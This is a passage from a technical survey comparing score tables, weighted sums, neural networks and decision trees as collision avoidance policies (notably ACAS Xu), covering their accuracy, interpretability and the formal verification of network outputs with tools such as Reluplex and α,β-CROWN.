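The asymmetric loss also caused the other defect. ACAS Xu adjusts its scores in flight, for example by penalizing weak turns after a strong one, and designers use these adjustments to tune the system. The loss had widened the gap between the best score and the next best, so the adjustments often no longer changed the advisory. The solution was to apply the adjustments to the table first and train the networks to preserve the resulting advisories.

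The final networks had 1.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, which is effectively a tie. If every encounter counted equally, the totals would be 1,451 and 1,472, and chance alone can easily move such a count by 75. The sequence of versions is more informative, because the first networks' plotted advisories looked much like the table's, and the researchers found only through simulation that these networks were 25% worse.

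### Training a network without a table

A network can't be trained to copy a table until someone has computed the table. In *UAV Collision Avoidance Policy Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfe instead trained a deep Q-network directly on simulated encounters to save time, using the seven state variables of ACAS Xu. Designers try many penalty settings, and each one took about 60 hours of value iteration (repeated dynamic programming updates) on a 16-core machine. Training a network took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the search for settings that worked.

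Wulfe tested the policies on 10,000 encounters from a statistical model of real flight paths. The networks had trained on simpler trajectories.

| Policy | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Table from value iteration | 19 | 55.1% |
| Network with the table's grid-based transitions | 17 | 54.6% |
| Network with 1% dropout | 28 | 48.8% |
| Network without dropout | 195 | 55.3% |
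| Network with double Q-learning | 36 | 56.8% |
| Network with standard Q-learning | 194 | 46.5% |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Double Q-learning uses one copy of the network to select the next action and another to estimate its value, which reduces overestimation. Wulfe concluded that a deep Q-network can outperform value iteration in quality and speed.

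Wulfe's collision rates are too uncertain to show that the network is safer than the table. If the 10,000 encounters were equally weighted, a single near mid-air collision would give a rate of 100 per million, so the reported 17 and 19 per million cannot be plain frequencies. Most likely each encounter has a weight, as in the simulations of Julian and colleagues, and the reported probability is the total weight of the encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. Wulfe describes no weights and gives no confidence intervals. If the weights add up to 1, an average encounter weighs 100 per million, and the network's advantage of 2 per million is a fiftieth of that.

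Tuning made a far larger difference than the choice between network and table. The worst variant had 197 near mid-air collisions per million, nearly twelve times as many as the best. This spread may depend on very few encounters. Wulfe's ten network results fall into two groups, one from 17 to 36 and the other from 191 to 197. A single encounter with a weight of about 160 per million would produce this pattern if some networks avoided a near mid-air collision in it and others did not. Wulfe used the same small encounter set throughout the study and warns of overfitting to it.

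Wulfe observed that when the size of each update was capped, a popular way to stabilise training, the network never learned to avoid reversals properly. This happened because reversals are rare and their large penalty reaches the network only through a few large updates. The observation matters for any rare, heavily penalised event.

A later experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where much of ACAS X originated, produced results unfavourable to the network. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), Cone, Owen and colleagues trained a deep Q-network that gives horizontal and vertical advisories together. ACAS Xu uses separate tables for the two because a single table would take terabytes. The tests used 50,000 encounters, half of which would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody manoeuvred.

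The ACAS Xu tables had 983 near mid-air collisions per million encounters. The network had 6,200 with its original penalty settings and 2,400 after tuning, with an alert rate similar to that of the tables (22% against 19%). Even this comparison favours the network, because Cone and colleagues selected the best of three networks for each setting and made the final comparison on the encounters they had used for tuning.

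Training was also unstable. Three networks with identical settings but different random starting weights alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. The researchers therefore had to train three networks for each of 147 settings, which took roughly 2,600 hours of graphics processor time at six hours per network. Many networks learned to alert almost always, perhaps because about 40% of the training encounters led to a near mid-air collision unless the aircraft manoeuvred. To discourage this, Cone and colleagues gave the alert rate a weight of 0.80 in their tuning objective and near mid-air collisions only 0.05, which may explain part of the remaining safety gap.

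The two studies do not contradict each other outright, because their setups differed. Wulfe's network had seven inputs, imitated the table's grid-based transitions and used penalties that designers had already tuned for the table. The Lincoln Laboratory network had 25 inputs and had to coordinate two kinds of manoeuvre. Dynamic programming gives the same table every time for a given model and reward, a practical advantage that a single row of collision rates does not show.

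### Weighted sums of hand-built features

Sunberg and colleagues used a weighted sum for a drone that flies at 30 m/s towards a goal and meets an intruder flying at 60 m/s. Both fly at constant speed in one horizontal plane. The drone has perfect sensors, and the intruder turns at random without reacting to the drone.

The designers first tried a small set of global features, such as distance and heading, but learning failed to converge. They then used 1,813 features, nearly all of which correspond to points on two grids. One grid covers the drone's distance, bearing and heading relative to the intruder, and the other covers its distance and bearing to the goal. Each of these features is its grid point's share in an interpolation, so its fitted weight is the value stored at that point. The value function is therefore close to the sum of two small tables. A single grid over all six position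 and heading variables, with ten points for each, would need a million entries. The designers could use far fewer because they judged that danger depends on relative position and that the value of being near the goal can be added separately.

According to the experiment's parameter table, each round of value iteration sampled 10,000 states and drew 20 random intruder movements for each state, which makes 7 million simulated intruder steps over 35 rounds. Fitting a second policy, described next, used 50,000 states per round, or 35 million steps in total. A final step, which converts the value function into the form that the drone uses in flight, added another million. The researchers repeated the calculation for each setting of the collision penalty.

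The experiments compared three ways of controlling the drone. The simplest was a fixed rule that steers as close to the goal as it can while keeping a set distance from the intruder, assuming the intruder flies straight. The second used the same rule, but an optimised policy adjusted the distance from moment to moment. The third optimised the turn rate directly, without the rule, and needed 35 million steps.

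Sunberg and colleagues measured safety by the risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. They estimated it from 10,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if the drone held its course. They used a separate set of 10,000 encounters to measure how often each system made the drone leave its planned path. At a risk ratio of 5%, the adjustable rule caused 18% more deviations than direct optimisation, and the fixed rule caused 31% more.

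These percentages are interpolated between a few tested settings and have no error bars. For a true risk ratio of 5%, chance alone would spread estimates from 10,000 encounters between about 4.6% and 5.4%. The drone also met the same kind of intruder in testing as in optimisation, so the experiment does not show how the ranking would change if intruders behaved differently. Most importantly, both optimised policies used the same kind of features, so the experiment does not show whether a network would have done better than the weighted sum. The 18% is the penalty for restricting the drone to manoeuvres that a trusted rule allows.

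For a large comparison of fixed features with a deep network, one has to turn to video games. Deep Q-networks became famous for playing Atari games far better than earlier programs, which used weighted sums of fixed features. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) asked how much of that success came from learning features and how much from assumptions built into the network. They kept the weighted sum and added features for the relative positions of coloured patches, then for movement between frames, and finally for connected blobs of one colour. The first addition alone changed the average Pong result from a 19-point loss to a 5-point win.

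With all three changes, Liang and colleagues trained for 200 million frames on each of 49 games, 24 times per game. The median run beat the deep Q-network's score in 21 games, and the best run beat it in 32. On an ordinary processor, the weighted sum made 56 to 300 decisions per second, while the network made about five. However, the published deep Q-network scores came from a single training run per game, using the best weights found during that run. For that reason, Liang and colleagues call a principled comparison "essentially impossible", and they judge their features competitive but probably slightly worse overall.

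Collision avoidance already uses the first of these improvements. The ACAS Xu variables are relative to the ownship, so the networks don't have to learn from data that absolute position is irrelevant. Part of their performance therefore comes from hand-built features.

### Hand-built structure inside a network

Several avoidance studies give a network some hand-built structure and measure how much this helps. In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk partly hidden by an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians, and allowed each method one million samples of experience.

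The first method was a deep Q-network that took all the pedestrians as input at once. The second used a network trained on encounters with one pedestrian. This network ran once for each pedestrian present, and the car scored each action by its worst result over all of them. The third method split the samples, using half to train the single-pedestrian network and half to train a second network that corrects the combined scores.

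| Method | Average time to cross (s) |
|---|---|
| Network trained on all pedestrians at once | 10.70 |
| Worst single-pedestrian score | 9.65 |
| Worst single-pedestrian score plus learned correction | 8.38 |

These are the fastest policies of each kind that had no collision in 1,000 simulated crossings. Taking the worst score worked better than adding the scores up, which gave 10.06 seconds without a correction and 9.84 with one. The safety evidence is thin, since a policy that collides in three of every thousand crossings on average would still have about a 5% chance of no collisions in 1,000 runs. Bouton and colleagues also selected these policies from a search over training settings, which makes it more likely that luck explains the absence of collisions. The saving in data is more convincing, because the corrected policies learned from half as many samples in the full problem and needed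 far less random exploration. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same correction to aircraft with several intruders.

Hand-built inputs also help a network generalise. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, simulated an underwater robot that collects information at some points of a grid and delivers it at others. They trained one network on ten features, such as the distance to the nearest collection point, and another on a raw encoding of the map and the robot's state, which takes 246 numbers on a 7 × 7 grid. Both were trained for 8,000 episodes. The raw version fitted its training data better but did worse on new layouts, completing 95% of 300 test missions against 100% for the feature version. The feature version also worked on a 12 × 12 grid without retraining, while the raw version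 could not take an input of that size.

However, neither network steered around obstacles. A single network for the whole task had failed to learn a workable policy, so Patel and Ruszczyński used an exact shortest-path search to plan the path and had the network decide only whether to collect or deliver next. On a fully known grid, the search avoids obstacles without any learning.

Building structure into a policy can also lose its advantage as training data increase. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes flights through narrow mazes under a network whose last layer changes any command that violates a safety constraint. With the smallest training set, a policy trained with this layer reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights, while a policy given the layer only after training reached it in 60. Neither policy touched a wall. With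 more training data, the policy given the layer afterwards reached the goal more often than the one trained with it. Comparing policies at one data size can therefore mislead, and most avoidance studies report only one.

### The missing three-way comparison

No study seems to have trained a table, a weighted sum of hand-built features and a deep network on the same avoidance task, with the same data and test encounters. The 2018 compression paper by Julian and colleagues comes closest. It compares a table with linear regression, decision trees and networks, but the regression used raw variables rather than hand-built features, and only the table and the networks were tested in simulated encounters. The models also had only to copy a known solution, which is easier than learning one from experience.

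Recent work mostly compares networks with methods other than tables or hand-built features. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) compares learned policies for small drones with a hand-written rule and a random policy. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two learned policies on scaled-down cars, where they avoided 60% and 30% of head-on collisions. A conventional controller that repeatedly optimises a short planned path avoided 10%. The paper attributes this poor result to the controller's computing time, so the test is better evidence about computing delay than about how best to represent a value function.

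Few studies compare a table directly with a network, and those that do are small. In *Pragmatic Implementation of Reinforcement Algorithms For Path Finding On Raspberry Pi* (2021), a study of a small wheeled robot, a table did better on courses with few obstacles and a deep Q-network did better on courses with many. This is consistent with tables growing with the size of the problem, but the published samples of training time are too few to show how many obstacles it takes for the network to do better.

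The sample counts do not show whether networks need less data than weighted sums, either. Sunberg and colleagues used 7 to 35 million simulated steps with weighted sums for one intruder, while Bouton and colleagues allowed one million samples with networks for up to ten pedestrians. But the tasks, the noise and the standard of success all differ, and Sunberg and colleagues did not report whether fewer steps would have sufficed.

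A better design varies the amount of data and tests whether the differences exceed chance. *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions* (2025) does this for two vehicles that respond to each other. It compares a network that predicts the value with one that predicts how the value changes with the state, which is the quantity the controller uses. Their prediction errors were statistically indistinguishable, but the second network led to significantly fewer collisions. The paper conjectures that variance is the cause, because the value network's predictions depended more on which training examples it received.

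## How far people can read and predict each kind of policy

Simulation revealed that the first small ACAS Xu networks were less safe than the table, but people had to work out why. Julian and colleagues found the causes by examining the regions where the networks fitted the table poorly. Such an investigation is easier with some policies than with others, and researchers usually call the easier ones interpretable. The word covers at least three abilities, each of which an experiment could measure:

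- tracing a manoeuvre back to the requirement or assumption that produced it
- predicting the manoeuvre in a state that the person has not seen before
- finding the source of a fault and repairing it without causing new ones

Most definitions concern whether people can predict a policy's actions. A policy is "simulatable" if a person can work through its computation. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between computing the action for one state and reading the whole policy. In a decision tree, one decision takes only a few yes-or-no questions even if the tree has thousands of leaves (the end points that give the action), but nobody could read all the leaves. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) uses a weaker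 term for such cases, "decomposable", which means that a person can understand each part separately, however many parts there are.

### Tables and weighted sums

A score table is the easiest kind of policy to trace, because every score follows from the encounter model and the penalties. A designer can also split a score by penalty. In the textbook example, the climb advisory's score of −0.26 consists of −0.25 for the risk of a near miss and −0.01 for the change of advisory. A designer can split a network's scores the same way by training a separate output for each penalty. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) reports that researchers have applied this technique, called reward decomposition, to aircraft collision avoidance.

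A person can predict the table's advisory exactly by looking it up, though nobody can memorise its 600 million scores. Correcting one wrong entry is usually not enough to repair the table, because whatever caused the error has usually affected many others. The computed vertical policy in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) tended to advise "clear of conflict" when a near mid-air collision was imminent and unavoidable. The researchers left the scores unchanged and added a rule that, with less than six seconds to go, the system gives the advisory listed for six seconds to go.

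A short weighted sum can do well on all three abilities. For example, the car policy brakes once d − v²/8 falls to zero. The weight 1/8 equals 1/(2 × 4), which is right for brakes that deliver 4 m/s². A reviewer who knows that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a wet one can see that the car will stop with room to spare on the dry road and brake too late on the wet one. Changing the weight to 1/6 corrects the policy for the wet road at every speed.

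The drone policy of Sunberg and colleagues is also a weighted sum, but nearly all of its 1,813 weights are values at the points of its two grids. Within each grid, the interpolation shares add up to 1, so adding 10 to every weight in one grid and subtracting 10 from every weight in the other would leave the scores unchanged wherever both grids apply. A single weight therefore can't be interpreted on its own, and a person has to run the calculation to know which way the drone will turn.

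Familiar variables don't guarantee a sensible policy either. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted simple policies to the choices of trained networks. For a simulated lunar lander, one such policy computes a single weighted sum of height, speed, tilt and other physical quantities, then rounds it to a whole number, where 0 means do nothing, 1 the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. Every term is readable, but the numbers are only labels, so a sum halfway between 1 (left engine) and 3 (right engine) fires the main engine, and the lander crashed under this policy. Another policy, which computes a separate weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, kept 99% of the same network's reward.

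### What 600,000 parameters leave to read

*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* is one of many papers that study the 45 small ACAS Xu networks. According to this 2019 paper, each has 300 hidden units spread evenly over six layers. The choice of network already accounts for τ and the previous advisory, which leaves five inputs. Each unit has one weight per input and one constant, so the count for one network is:

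| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 50 × (5 + 1) | 300 |
| Five further hidden layers | 5 × 50 × (50 + 1) | 12,750 |
| Output layer | 5 × (50 + 1) | 255 |
| Total | | 13,305 |

The 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters. A person computing one advisory by hand would need 13,000 multiplications, which would take 36 hours at ten seconds each.

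Networks are hard to read partly because of their size and partly because no parameter belongs to a particular encounter or requirement. A reader therefore can't trace an advisory to a single parameter or repair a fault by editing one. When a network copies a table, engineers can compare the two at every grid point and trace the table's scores to the penalties. A network that learned directly from simulated encounters has no table to compare with.

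### What a policy plot shows and hides

Since a network's parameters are unreadable, researchers usually look at its behaviour. A policy plot is a map with the ownship at a fixed position. The colour at each point shows the advisory the policy would give if the intruder were there, and the edges between colours are the switching boundary. Plots make it easy to spot ragged edges, holes in an alerting region, or left turns where one would expect right turns.

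A plot varies two of the seven ACAS Xu variables and fixes the other five. On the grid that Boniol and colleagues used, those five have 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 × 5 = 280,800 combinations, each with its own plot. Looking at every plot for ten seconds would take 780 hours. The relative heading, τ and the previous advisory change during an encounter, so one encounter spans multiple plots and no single plot shows how it ends. A fault confined to a thin strip, such as the angle-wrapping fault in the ACAS Xu networks, is easy to miss.

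With more aircraft, a plot shows an even thinner slice of the possible states. For an encounter between four aircraft, *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* fixed every heading and the positions of three aircraft, and varied only the position of the fourth. The plots showed that the learned correction made the alerting area more compact, but it took simulation to determine whether this was safer.

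### Extracting a decision tree from a network

Instead of studying the network, one can train a more readable policy to imitate it. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It starts from a trained network and its scores and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in simulation and record the states it visits. The network flies the first round, and the latest tree flies the later ones.
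2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample in which each state's probability is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the best and the worst action.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Letting the tree fly matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit.

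The third step makes the tree most accurate where a wrong choice does the most harm. In the textbook aircraft example, the gap at 49.5 m is −0.26 − (−0.76) = 0.50. At 60 m and at 40 m no advisory can change the outcome, so the gap is only the 0.01 penalty. VIPER would therefore sample the 49.5 m state 50 times as often as either of the others.

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, the older method it builds on, on the video game Pong. DAgger treats all mistakes as equally serious. The inputs were the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, and the highest possible score was 21.

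| Pong score | Nodes in the smallest VIPER tree | Nodes in the smallest DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The 769-node tree matched the network's perfect score over 50 games, but gaining the last point required a tree six times larger. That is a bad sign for collision avoidance, where the rare failures are the ones that matter. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged robot run, a tree with 9,757 nodes still earned 4% less reward than the network.

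The Pong tree was much easier to verify than a comparable network. For five random states, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could change without changing the action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For the network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons also reflect differences between the verification programs.

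One can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's decision, but people cannot simulate the deep trees, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) pruned extracted trees without an immediate loss of reward, though performance suffered once the trees became too small.

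An extracted tree also does little to help trace the policy's behavior to a requirement. Its thresholds are fitted to the network's choices, so a reader can see that the policy turns at 8,000 ft but not why the designer would want that.

### A tree with formulas in its leaves

Gjærum and colleagues used a linear model tree, which has a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action, to explain a network that docks a ship. The network takes nine inputs, such as the distance to the berth, and sets five outputs, the forces and angles of the thrusters. They built the tree by sampling states at random, fitting a first version, letting it steer, and collecting more data from the runs that failed.

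The finished tree had 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15, and its outputs differed from the network's by 8 to 9% of their range on average. It hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network. Each leaf has a separate formula for every output, with nine weights and a constant, so the tree contains about 34,000 numbers, compared with about 166,000 in the network. Gjærum and colleagues therefore call the tree decomposable but not simulatable.

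In Gjærum and colleagues' design, the network steers while the tree runs alongside it and reports how much each variable contributed to the output. The explanation describes the tree, so it is accurate for the network only to the extent that the two agree. They differed most clearly in runs where the network crashed, which are the runs an investigator would most want to understand. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using large disagreements as an alarm.

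Agreement with the network is a poor guide to a policy's performance. In one lunar lander experiment by Qian and colleagues, a tree chose the network's action in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's reward, while a set of weighted sums chose it in 73% of states and earned 198%. This network was weak, so imitating it less closely did no harm.

### Training a small tree directly

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the tree directly instead of by imitation. Ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps, which doesn't work with yes-or-no questions. Earlier methods trained a soft tree, in which each question weighs all variables and sends part of the decision down both branches, and simplified it after training. In a lane-keeping task, this simplification cut the reward from 465 to −43,526. Paleja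 and colleagues instead simplified the tree at every training step, so it acts on yes-or-no questions about single variables throughout. They used the soft version only to work out how to adjust the weights.

The test simulated a Michigan highway, where a car had to merge, change lanes and exit. The best tree, with four leaves and 49 parameters, caused no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten drives. A network with 862 parameters did equally well, while one with 71,426 collided once, braked hard twice and made three unsafe lane changes. But ten drives is a small sample, and other trees similar in size to the best one made up to 30 unsafe lane changes.

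Small trees are also quick to check. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the state space, so a program can visit every box once and compute the range of outputs there, in time proportional to the size of the tree. For ReLU networks the same problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long computing times in the worst case. These results apply only to open-loop properties, since a closed-loop proof must also follow the vehicle from box to box over time.

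Kohler and colleagues asked more generally which kind of policy is easiest to read. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate networks on control tasks, simulated robots and video games, then rewrote the policies as plain step-by-step programs. They estimated the human effort needed to read each program from its length and the time a computer takes to make one decision with it. Trees ran faster than networks, but small networks could be shorter than trees with a similar number of parameters. The best trade-off between readability and performance was a small network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong. No readable policy solved an undersea game with 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be, which favours simple policies for ACAS Xu because it has only seven.

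### What people managed in experiments

Few researchers have tested people, and computing time is only a substitute for doing so. Paleja and colleagues asked 34 participants to compute the output of a small tree, of the same tree written out as a paragraph, and of a network. Compared with the network, participants were more accurate with the tree and faster with both the tree and the paragraph. They did not improve with practice, and a picture of the traffic did not help. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people four such questions about a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man. Its inputs are 16 unnamed features that a network extracts from the screen, so a person could answer correctly without knowing what the character was about to do.

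Both experiments measured whether people can carry out a calculation with the policy in front of them. For collision avoidance, it would be more useful to know whether people can predict a manoeuvre from the situation alone. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to testing this by asking observers of simulated rescue robots to predict a robot's next move after reading an explanation of its behaviour. No study seems to have planted a fault in a collision avoidance policy and measured whether reviewers found it.

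### A readable policy or a proof

Paleja and colleagues argue for readable policies in safety-critical use. People can read a small decision tree directly, whereas a separate explanation of a network may be wrong, or correct only near one state. Engineers can check the tree's edge cases and edit its thresholds, and insurers and police can see how a car reached a decision. A reader may also notice a problem that nobody thought to write a requirement for.

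Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also makes them hard to interpret, and that formal methods can provide the missing assurance. Unlike a person reading a policy, who considers only the states that come to mind, a proof covers every state in its scope. Claims that a policy is readable are also often untested. For example, *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) defines an interpretable policy as a decision tree that tests weighted sums, but Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

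Readability and automated proof were both useful in one of Bastani and colleagues' experiments. The researchers extracted a tree with only 31 nodes for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off the far wall. The tree was small enough to read in full and played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automated prover found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillated and missed. The tree's readability made the repair easy. The researchers examined that case by hand, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one node to correct it. The prover confirmed that the repaired tree never loses.

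The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it. But Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. A proved tree is better evidence than an unproved network, but it is not obvious that an unproved tree is.

People still have to read the property a proof establishes and the assumptions it makes. These are usually much shorter than the policy, but they can be hard to understand too. *STL* (2023), named after a logic for stating requirements about signals over time, criticises the formal methods literature for calling such specifications interpretable without testing whether people understand them. A reviewer who misreads the specification may accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

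For stated properties such as the absence of near mid-air collisions, proof is stronger evidence than reading the policy, which is most useful for questioning assumptions and diagnosing failures. A designer can have both proof and readability where a small tree performs as well as a network, but ACAS Xu does not look like such a case. The decision trees that Julian and colleagues fitted to its table were much less accurate than the large network, even when the trees were far too large to read. VIPER's weighting might produce better trees, since theirs were fitted to the scores. A designer can also put the readable part on top, as Sunberg and colleagues did with their trusted rule, though this led to 18% more deviations. People can then predict what kind of manoeuvre the drone will make, but not how much distance it will keep.

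## Proofs about a network's outputs

An open-loop property of a network has the standard form that for every input x in a region X, the output N(x) satisfies a condition C. For ACAS Xu, X might be all encounters with the intruder close and directly ahead, and C might be that the advisory is not "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier searches X for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks C. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

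A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it always returns a result. Making a verifier sound, complete and fast is hard.

### Why each ReLU unit doubles the cases

The network f(v) that approximates the car's stopping distance has three ReLU units, each either active or at zero, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Within one combination f is a straight line, which is easy to check. Only four of the eight can occur, because a speed above 15 m/s is also above 10 and 5. Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so one of the small ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units, has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

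Most of those combinations cannot occur either, but finding out which ones can is hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each clause in these puzzles lists three statements, at least one of which must be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not. The sum over all clauses can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

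### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex was the first to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges, then corrects one variable at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

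Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden units whose output equals its input for inputs from 0 to 1. The question is whether any such input gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equations now require the hidden units' outputs to add up to 0.5, so Reluplex sets the first unit's output to 0.5.
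3. That unit's input is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. The equations then require the network's input to be 0.5 and the second unit's input to be −0.5. A ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which is the value the second unit's output already has.

Every condition now holds, and Reluplex has found an input without splitting into cases. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. As it searches, it also tightens the range of each variable, and a unit whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no more repairs or splits. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, they didn't need to split on the rest.

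Five general-purpose solvers attempted eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Realistic properties took Reluplex far longer, and one property of a single network took 50 hours.

### Bounding the output over a whole box

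Most of today's fastest verifiers bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs at once. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, layer by layer.

Suppose the car brakes half a metre earlier than f(v) requires. The property to prove is f(v) + 0.5 ≥ v²/10 for every speed from 0 to 20 m/s. In the box from 19.75 to 20 m/s, the four terms of f are at least 9.875, 14.75, 9.75 and 4.75, so f is at least 39.125. With the margin this is 39.625 m, but v²/10 can be as high as 40 m. The property holds throughout this box, but the check fails because interval arithmetic pairs the lowest f, which occurs at 19.75 m/s, with the longest stopping distance, which occurs at 20 m/s.

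In a box half as wide, from 19.875 to 20 m/s, f is at least 39.5625 m. Adding the margin gives 40.0625 m, so the check succeeds. Boxes 0.125 m/s wide also work at all other speeds, so 160 boxes prove the property.

A margin of 0.25 m requires boxes half as wide, so 320 of them. With no margin, no number of boxes is enough, because f is exactly 40 m at 20 m/s and the lower limit for any box that ends there is below 40 m. A network with five inputs needs boxes in five dimensions, and halving every side multiplies their number by 2⁵, or 32.

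Linear bounds avoid this loss because they express the output in terms of the input. Between 15 and 20 m/s all three units are active, so f(v) = 3.5v − 30. The curve v²/10 bends upwards, so on this piece it never rises above the straight line joining its ends, which is also 3.5v − 30. The property therefore holds on this piece, with no margin at the ends. The same argument works from 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15 m/s, so four pieces replace 160 boxes.

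### Branch and bound

This example was easy because the pieces ended where the units switch on. When a unit may be on or off within a region, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the unit's input x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

When the car's speed is between 10 and 20 m/s, the first two units are active and the third has an input from −5 to 5. The lower line gives f(v) ≥ 2.5v − 15 + α(v − 15). On this range v²/10 is at most 3v − 20, so f(v) − v²/10 is at least 5 − v/2 + α(v − 15). The lowest value of this bound is −5 m both with α = 0, at 20 m/s, and with α = 1, at 10 m/s. With α = 0.5 the bound is −2.5 m everywhere, which is the best this method can do without splitting. Splitting on the third unit divides the range at 15 m/s, and the bound on f is exact on each half.

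α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the main track of the latest annual competition, applies this idea to large networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its main components, which work together roughly as follows:

1. Replace every undecided unit by its two lines and carry them through the layers. The result is a linear function of the inputs that lies below the quantity to be proved positive, and its minimum over a box is at a corner.
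2. Adjust all the α values, one or more per undecided unit, by gradient ascent to raise that minimum.
3. If the minimum is positive, the box is finished. Otherwise split it, either by dividing an input range or by treating one unit as active in one half and inactive in the other.
4. Compute new bounds for both halves. When the split is on a unit, a multiplier called β brings the sign of the unit's input into the bound as an extra constraint.
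5. Repeat until every box is finished, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

A graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. The tool can also add constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and on smaller networks it can solve the problem with an exact optimiser.

The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

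### Why proofs are hardest near a boundary

To prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in some region, a verifier has to show that another advisory always scores better there. Where the gap between the scores is wide, rough bounds over a large box of inputs are enough. The gap shrinks to zero at a switching boundary, where the network's preferred advisory changes, so the bounds have to be very tight just beside it.

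Verifiers reduce the computation by splitting only the boxes that fail. With interval bounds and a margin of 0.5 m, starting with the whole speed range and halving each failing box takes 67 boxes for the car instead of 160. Halving the margin raises this to 95, far less than double. Splitting only the failing boxes helps less in higher dimensions. The car's network touches the safety boundary at single points, but with five inputs a switching boundary is a four-dimensional surface, and halving the side lengths of the boxes along it multiplies their number by about 16.

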